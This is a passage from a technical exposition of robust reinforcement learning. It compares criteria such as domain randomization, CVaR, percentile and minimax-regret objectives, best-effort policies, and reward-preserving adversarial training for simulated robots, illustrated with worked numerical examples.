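where ω is a probability distribution over the uncertainty set. Domain randomization does this in a simulator. At the start of each episode the program draws new values for friction, mass or motor strength, and the policy learns from whatever it meets. There is no adversary to train. *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient* (2018) applies the same idea to robust MDPs and calls the average the soft-robust objective.

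A rare kernel, however bad, has little influence on an average. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026) make this objection to domain randomization in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In the table, the fast policy has the best average although it earns nothing on ice. If the chance of a wet floor stays at 20 percent, the slow policy becomes the best only when the chance of ice exceeds 47 percent. In the tests by Zouitine and colleagues on simulated robots, domain randomization likewise did well on average but poorly under the worst fixed parameters.

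The answer also depends on ω. If the three floors were equally likely, the moderate policy would have the best average. Designers who draw parameters uniformly from a range have chosen a similar ω, whether or not they have reason to think the values equally likely.

*Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient* draws each state's transition probabilities independently, which can distort the average. In the earlier example, the vehicle passes the two junctions with probabilities p and 1 − p, so its chance of passing both is 0.16 whether p is 0.2 or 0.8. If the two values are equally likely, drawing them independently for each junction gives an average probability of 0.5 per junction and a 0.25 chance of passing both. Ignoring the link between the junctions, which made the worst case too pessimistic, therefore makes the average too optimistic.

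According to Grand-Clément, maximizing the average return is intractable in general when the transition kernel is drawn once and then kept fixed, even with only two possible kernels. Domain randomization with a neural network uses whatever policy training finds, which may not be optimal.

### Kernels that change at every step

The problem becomes easy to solve again if a new kernel applies at every step, but then the softening largely disappears, even though the adversary seems weaker. In a distributionally robust MDP, the adversary chooses only a probability distribution over kernels, from a permitted set. The transition probabilities are then drawn from that distribution at each step, independently for each state, and the planner never sees the draw.

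Grand-Clément proves that the result is nevertheless an ordinary robust MDP. If the planner cannot see the kernel and a new one applies at the next step, the chance of reaching any state is its average over the possible kernels. Suppose that p in the three-state example is 0 or 1 with equal probability and changes at random at each visit to s₀. Either action then leads to the good state half the time, as if p were always 0.5. So only the mean kernel of the adversary's chosen distribution matters. The set of mean kernels is s-rectangular, and if it is also closed and convex, the methods for s-rectangular sets find the best policy. Letting the adversary change the distribution over time makes no difference.

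For example, if a designer knows only that p is 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 1, and otherwise 0, the mean of p can be anywhere from 0.3 to 1. The best policy is therefore the coin toss again, with its guaranteed return of 2.37.

A policy becomes less cautious only if the set of possible mean values of p shrinks. Suppose the nominal value of 0.8 applies with probability one half at each visit, and otherwise the adversary picks p from 0.3 to 1. The mean then lies between 0.55 and 0.9, so the planner can safely take a₁ every time, which guarantees 2.61. But the designer could have obtained the same policy by restricting p to between 0.55 and 0.9 directly.

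### Weighing the nominal model against the worst case

A designer who trusts the nominal model but also fears the worst case can maximize a weighted sum,

w R(π, P̄) + (1 − w) min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P).

This requires a nominal model, an uncertainty set and a weight w, but no probabilities for the other kernels. The fast policy is the best of the three at w = ½, and the slow policy is best when w is below 4/9. The moderate policy is not best at any value of w, because the sum does not include performance on the wet floor, where that policy does well.

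A large w can leave the worst case almost unprotected. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2021) constructs a problem with two kernels in which the policy that is optimal for the nominal kernel has a far lower worst-case return than the robust policy. The gap is proportional to 1/(1 − γ), which is the fastest that the difference between any two policies' returns can grow, so the nominal policy's worst case can be about as bad as an arbitrary policy's.

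The weighted sum is also harder to optimize than either of its parts. Once the worst kernel is known, the problem reduces to optimizing an average over two fixed kernels, the intractable problem that Grand-Clément describes.

### Percentiles

The percentile criterion, which Delage and Mannor studied in 2010, looks for the highest return y that some policy reaches with a chosen confidence:

max over π and y of y, such that Pr[ R(π, P) ≥ y ] ≥ 1 − δ.

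The probability comes from a distribution over transition kernels, usually the posterior given some data. The designer chooses δ. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* gives 0.05 as a common choice and requires δ to be below one half.

In the robot example, δ = 0.1 makes the moderate policy best, because it earns at least 7 with 90 percent probability. At δ = 0.05 the designer can no longer disregard the ice, and the slow policy is best. At δ = 0.3 the fast policy is best, with a return of 10. The criterion does not depend on how bad the excluded outcomes are, so the moderate policy would still score 7 even if it earned −1,000 on ice.

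This problem is NP-hard in general, but *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an easier case from Delage and Mannor's work, in which the transition probabilities are known and the uncertain rewards have a Gaussian prior. The problem then becomes a second-order cone program, a convex problem that standard software solves efficiently.

The value-iteration method of Lobo and colleagues only approximates the criterion. It provides a confidence guarantee for the value of every state, but the criterion concerns only the return from the starting states. The method therefore optimizes a lower bound on the criterion, so its policies are still somewhat more cautious than necessary.

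### Averages over the bad tail

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does account for how bad the bad outcomes are, because it is the average over the worst fraction λ of outcomes. With λ = 0.2, the worst fifth of the robot's possible conditions consists of all the ice and half of the wet floors. The moderate policy's average there is (1 + 7)/2 = 4, and the slow policy's is (4 + 5)/2 = 4.5, so the slow policy has the higher CVaR.

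An equivalent formula shows how CVaR relates to robust planning:

CVaR(X) = min over q of Σ q(i)X(i), with q(i) ≤ ω(i)/λ for each outcome i.

An adversary may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/λ, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. At λ = 0.2 the factor is 5, so the adversary can raise the chance of ice from 10 to 50 percent. At λ = 1 it can't change anything, and CVaR is the ordinary average. At λ = 0.1 or less it can make ice certain, and the criterion becomes maximin again.

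Researchers more often apply CVaR to the random outcome of a single run under a known kernel. The uncertainty set then depends on whether they apply it to the whole run or to each step. Suppose a site loses power only if the main supply fails and then the backup fails too, each with probability 0.1, so the probability of losing power is 0.01. With λ = 0.2, applying CVaR to the whole run lets the adversary raise that probability to 0.05. Applying it separately at each step lets the adversary raise both failure probabilities to 0.5, which raises the probability of losing power to 0.25.

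Grand-Clément shows that the step-by-step version corresponds to an ordinary (s,a)-rectangular set, in which no transition probability may exceed 1/λ times its nominal value, so robust value iteration can solve it. The whole-run version limits the product of the changes along each path. This limit ties together different states and times, and the worst transition probabilities may depend on the whole history. Neither version is always more cautious. In the chain of 20 steps that each succeed with probability 0.99, the whole-run version is more cautious at λ = 0.2, giving a success probability of 0.09 compared with 0.36 for the step-by-step version.

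Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and Their Connection to Risk Measures*, prove results of this kind for continuous states and finite horizons. For suitably chosen sets of distributions, the robust problem is equivalent to minimizing a coherent risk measure, a class that includes CVaR. A planner who averages over a tail therefore still uses an uncertainty set, but one determined by λ and the nominal probabilities.

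The adversary can also face a price instead of a limit. The entropic risk measure has two equal forms,

−(1/θ) log E[exp(−θX)] = min over q of { Σ q(i)X(i) + (1/θ) KL(q, p̄) },

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The adversary may choose any distribution that puts no probability on events that p̄ rules out, but pays more the further it moves from p̄. (CoDRA discourages large disturbances in a similar way.) In the earlier example with next states worth 10, 5 and 0 and a nominal expectation of 7.5, the entropic value is 6.2 at θ = 0.2 and 2.3 at θ = 1. This price splits into a separate charge for each step, which is not true of every such penalty. Grand-Clément notes that some researchers call this approach soft-robust too, although it involves no average over the uncertainty set.

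### Regret

Minimax regret compares a policy with the best one for the same conditions:

min over π of max over P in 𝒫 of [ max over π′ of R(π′, P) − R(π, P) ].

In the robot example, the slow policy's largest regret is 5, on the dry floor, and the fast policy's is 4, on ice. The moderate policy is never more than 3 short of the best policy, so it is the one to choose.

Minimax regret needs no probabilities. It is usually less cautious than maximin because conditions in which every policy fails, like the blocked highway lane, add no regret. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) recommends it for fields such as medicine, where regulators must examine a policy before use and a Bayesian learner that keeps adapting is less suitable.

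Regret is hard to compute because changing the kernel changes both returns in the formula, and choosing the worst transition for each state separately ignores this. According to the 2020 paper, an earlier method therefore replaced true regret with a sum of local comparisons between actions, which can be inaccurate for the policy as a whole. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) works with a finite list of possible MDPs, so one can at least compute the best return in each separately.

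A stranger weakness is that adding an option nobody would take can change the choice. For example, a reckless policy might earn 14 on a dry floor, −5 on a wet one and −10 on ice. Its largest regret is 14, so it would not be chosen. But once it is in the table, the moderate policy falls 6 short of the best return on a dry floor, while the fast policy is never more than 4 short on any floor. The preferred policy changes from moderate to fast, although neither policy's returns have changed.

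### Choosing among policies with the same worst case

Broad sets often leave several policies tied for the best worst-case performance. Abate and colleagues propose a way to choose among them without weakening the worst-case guarantee. One policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well under every kernel in the set and better under at least one. A policy is best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it. They prove that, for an s-rectangular set, some policy is both best-effort and optimal in the worst case.

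Blesch and Eisenhauer point out that if the uncertainty set contains every possible distribution, the ordinary policy may match the robust policy in the worst case and do better everywhere else.

The algorithm first runs robust value iteration and keeps all the actions that tie for best. It then runs value iteration again over those actions, using the kernel most favorable to the planner. If only one policy remains, it must be best-effort, since any policy that dominated it would have tied in the first run and done at least as well in the second. If several remain, the algorithm compares how quickly their returns improve as the kernel moves away from the worst one.

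Abate and colleagues tested this on a grid where a robot may slip and stay in place. Each direction had two actions, one with a fixed chance of slipping and one whose chance could be lower but never higher, so both had the same worst case. PRISM, a widely used program for analyzing MDPs, tended to choose whichever action came first in the file. With 10,000 states, it chose the better action in 21 to 85 percent of states, depending on the order. The second run raised this to 100 percent and added about six seconds to a run of about fifty seconds.

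The method needs no new parameter, but it can only break exact ties. It would prefer a policy that guarantees 4.00 and earns 5 on a dry floor to one that guarantees 3.99 and earns 9. Abate and colleagues leave near-ties to future work, and allowing them would mean choosing how much of the guarantee to give up. More than one policy can also be "best-effort". Suppose one of two tied policies earns 8 on a dry floor and 4 on a wet one, while the other earns 7 on both. Neither dominates the other, but the algorithm would select the first because it uses the most favorable kernel. A designer with a trusted nominal model could instead break the tie by nominal return. If only one tied policy has the highest nominal return, it is best-effort too, by the same argument.

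### Adding caution after training

Herremans and colleagues add the pessimism when the robot acts, without changing training. Their method requires an agent that has learned both a policy and a model of its environment. At each step, a planner uses the model to look several steps ahead. It shifts each predicted next state by up to a distance r in the direction that most lowers the agent's estimate of future reward, then looks for actions that do well despite these shifts. The designer can change r without retraining, and can restore the original policy by turning the planner off.

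A planner that searches for good outcomes in a learned model may find places where the model is wrong. The program therefore keeps several models and stops looking ahead when their predictions differ by more than a threshold. On Reacher, a simulated arm, the planner without this check performed worse than the original policy, but with the check it performed better.

The experiments used Reacher and Hopper, with five training runs each, and varied Reacher's damping and gear ratio and Hopper's torso mass and friction. Under these changes, returns fell less with pessimistic planning than with the unmodified policy. On Hopper, planning without the pessimistic shifts often brought no improvement, so the gain came from the shifts. On Reacher, planning without the shifts accounted for a considerable part of the gain.

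The method has no formal guarantee. The shifts lower the value that the agent learned in the undisturbed simulator, not its worst-case value, and only a one-step plan corresponds to a robust Bellman update. Planning can also take longer than a simulated step lasts. On Hopper, looking 20 steps ahead took 0.09 seconds per decision on a fast graphics processor, while each step lasts 0.008 seconds. The main experiments used 40-step plans. On Reacher, a five-step plan took 0.015 seconds, less than the 0.02-second step.

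### Attacks that leave the task possible

Training against a fixed strength of attack has a further problem, because the same disturbance can be harmless in one place and fatal in another. A robot can recover from a strong push or a badly distorted reading on open ground, but not on a narrow bridge. If the bridge is the only way to the goal, the robot learns nothing from falling off every time. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) therefore adjusts the strength to the situation. Earlier methods also regulated the adversary, but they follow the overall course of training and do not distinguish the bridge from the ground before it. A2P-SAC, for example, strengthens attacks while the protagonist is doing well and weakens them when training becomes unstable.

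An attack ξ is α-reward-preserving for action a in state s if

Q_ξ(s, a) ≥ Q_worst(s, a) + α( Q_nom(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a) ).

Each Q is the best return that any policy could still achieve after taking action a in state s. Q_nom is this return with no attack, Q_worst is the return under the worst attack in the uncertainty set, and Q_ξ is the return under ξ. If Q_nom is 10 and Q_worst is 2, α = 0.3 permits only attacks that keep Q_ξ at or above 2 + 0.3 × (10 − 2) = 4.4. At α = 0 the adversary may use any attack in the set, and at α = 1 it may not lower the best achievable return at all.

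If the adversary always pushes the value down to this limit, the planner ranks actions by α times their nominal value plus 1 − α times their worst-case value. This applies the earlier weighted sum to every state and action. The planner switches to a safer action when the gain in the worst case exceeds α/(1 − α) times the nominal loss. For the fast and slow robots, where the gain is 4 and the loss is 5, it switches when α is below 4/9.

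In general, however, no actual kernel produces exactly these values in every state, so a planner cannot insert them directly into the Bellman equation. Schott and colleagues first run ordinary and robust value iteration to find the limits. They then run a third iteration that starts with the full radius everywhere and slowly adjusts it for each state and action, reducing it where the attack lowers the value too much. This process converges to a solution that satisfies the limits, but not necessarily the best one.

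They demonstrate it on a grid with a goal worth 1 and several cells that end the task with a reward of −1. With a rather large uncertainty set, robust value iteration avoided the path to the goal. With α = 0.3 and the same set, the planner reached the goal while still allowing for errors in the dynamics.

A larger set does not always make this planner more careful. If the set is so broad that the worst attack reduces every action to the same value, the second term of the weighted sum is the same for all actions. The ranking then depends only on nominal values, and the ordinary policy remains optimal for every α above zero. Schott and colleagues point out that a policy trained this way may still learn to recover from disturbances, but nothing in the training favors a safer route. Training can favor safer routes only if the radius is small enough that some routes remain safer than others even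 in the worst case.

### A critic that sets the strength

Nobody can compute the best achievable returns for a robot, so the deep-learning version replaces them with estimates for a reference policy, a slightly delayed copy of the protagonist. A critic network estimates this policy's return from the current state if the adversary attacked now with strength η and used only reward-preserving attacks afterwards. A second network estimates the returns under no attack and under constant full-strength attacks. At each step, the program tries 40 strengths, from the maximum downward, and finds the largest that respects the limit.

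Attack strength is drawn at random so that only 1 percent of attacks exceed the strength found. Half are weaker than about 15 percent of that strength, so the protagonist mostly faces mild attacks and occasionally a severe one.

In experiments on HalfCheetah, Schott and colleagues trained a policy for 20 million steps without attacks, then for another 30 million with attacks on its observations. Each attack shifted the observation in the direction that, by the critic's estimate, would lead to the most harmful action. They compared reward-preserving attacks with attacks of constant strength and attacks whose strength was drawn uniformly from a range.

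Policies trained against an adversary of constant strength did well at that strength but much less well at weaker or stronger ones. Policies trained with uniformly drawn strengths did well over a wider range. Among the reward-preserving settings, values of α from 0.3 to 0.7 worked well and 0.6 worked best. In the main comparison, the policy trained with α = 0.6 had a higher return under attack than the alternatives and kept more of its undisturbed return. With other types of attack, some alternatives did slightly better at particular strengths.

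The evidence is limited to one robot, with three training runs per setting, and Schott and colleagues leave deep-learning experiments on attacks against the dynamics to future work. The test attacks were random or followed a gradient at each step. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, learned attackers, which plan ahead, did far more damage to HalfCheetah and other robots. It is also unclear how much of the advantage came from adjusting the attack strength state by state and how much from the mixture of mostly mild attacks, because neither alternative used a similar mixture. Training with that mixture at a fixed scale would separate the two explanations.

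### Who chooses the new parameter

Most of these methods replace the choice of an uncertainty set with another difficult choice, and several, including minimax regret and best-effort policies, still need the set. In domain randomization, the ranges for friction and mass have the same role as the radius. A percentile or a CVaR level can replace the radius if data provide the probabilities, but a designer who has only a simulator must invent them. Whether the designer assumes a 5 or a 10 percent chance of ice may then determine which policy is best.

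An advantage of the weights is that people without technical training can discuss them. A value of α = 0.6 means giving up one point of return in normal conditions only for a gain of more than 1.5 points in the worst case. A hospital or a robot's owner could say whether that exchange is reasonable, whereas few could give a sensible opinion on an L1 distance of 0.4. But the worst case depends on the uncertainty set, so the same α can lead to different behavior when the set's radius changes.

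The researchers set the parameters by trial. Schott and colleagues searched over α, the radius and a larger outer limit on the attacks, and the best combination used a radius of 0.3 and an outer limit of 0.5. They tested the trained policies at attack strengths from 0 to 0.2. The choice of parameters depends on this range, and a wider one might have favored a smaller α. Herremans and colleagues raised r until performance in the undisturbed simulator collapsed, then tightened the threshold on model disagreement and repeated the process until robustness stopped improving. This procedure finds the most caution the planner can apply without its performance collapsing, which may be more or less than the real errors require.

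Decision theory can make the choice more systematic but doesn't remove it. In the bus-engine problem of Blesch and Eisenhauer, a different confidence level was best under each criterion, so someone still had to choose the criterion.
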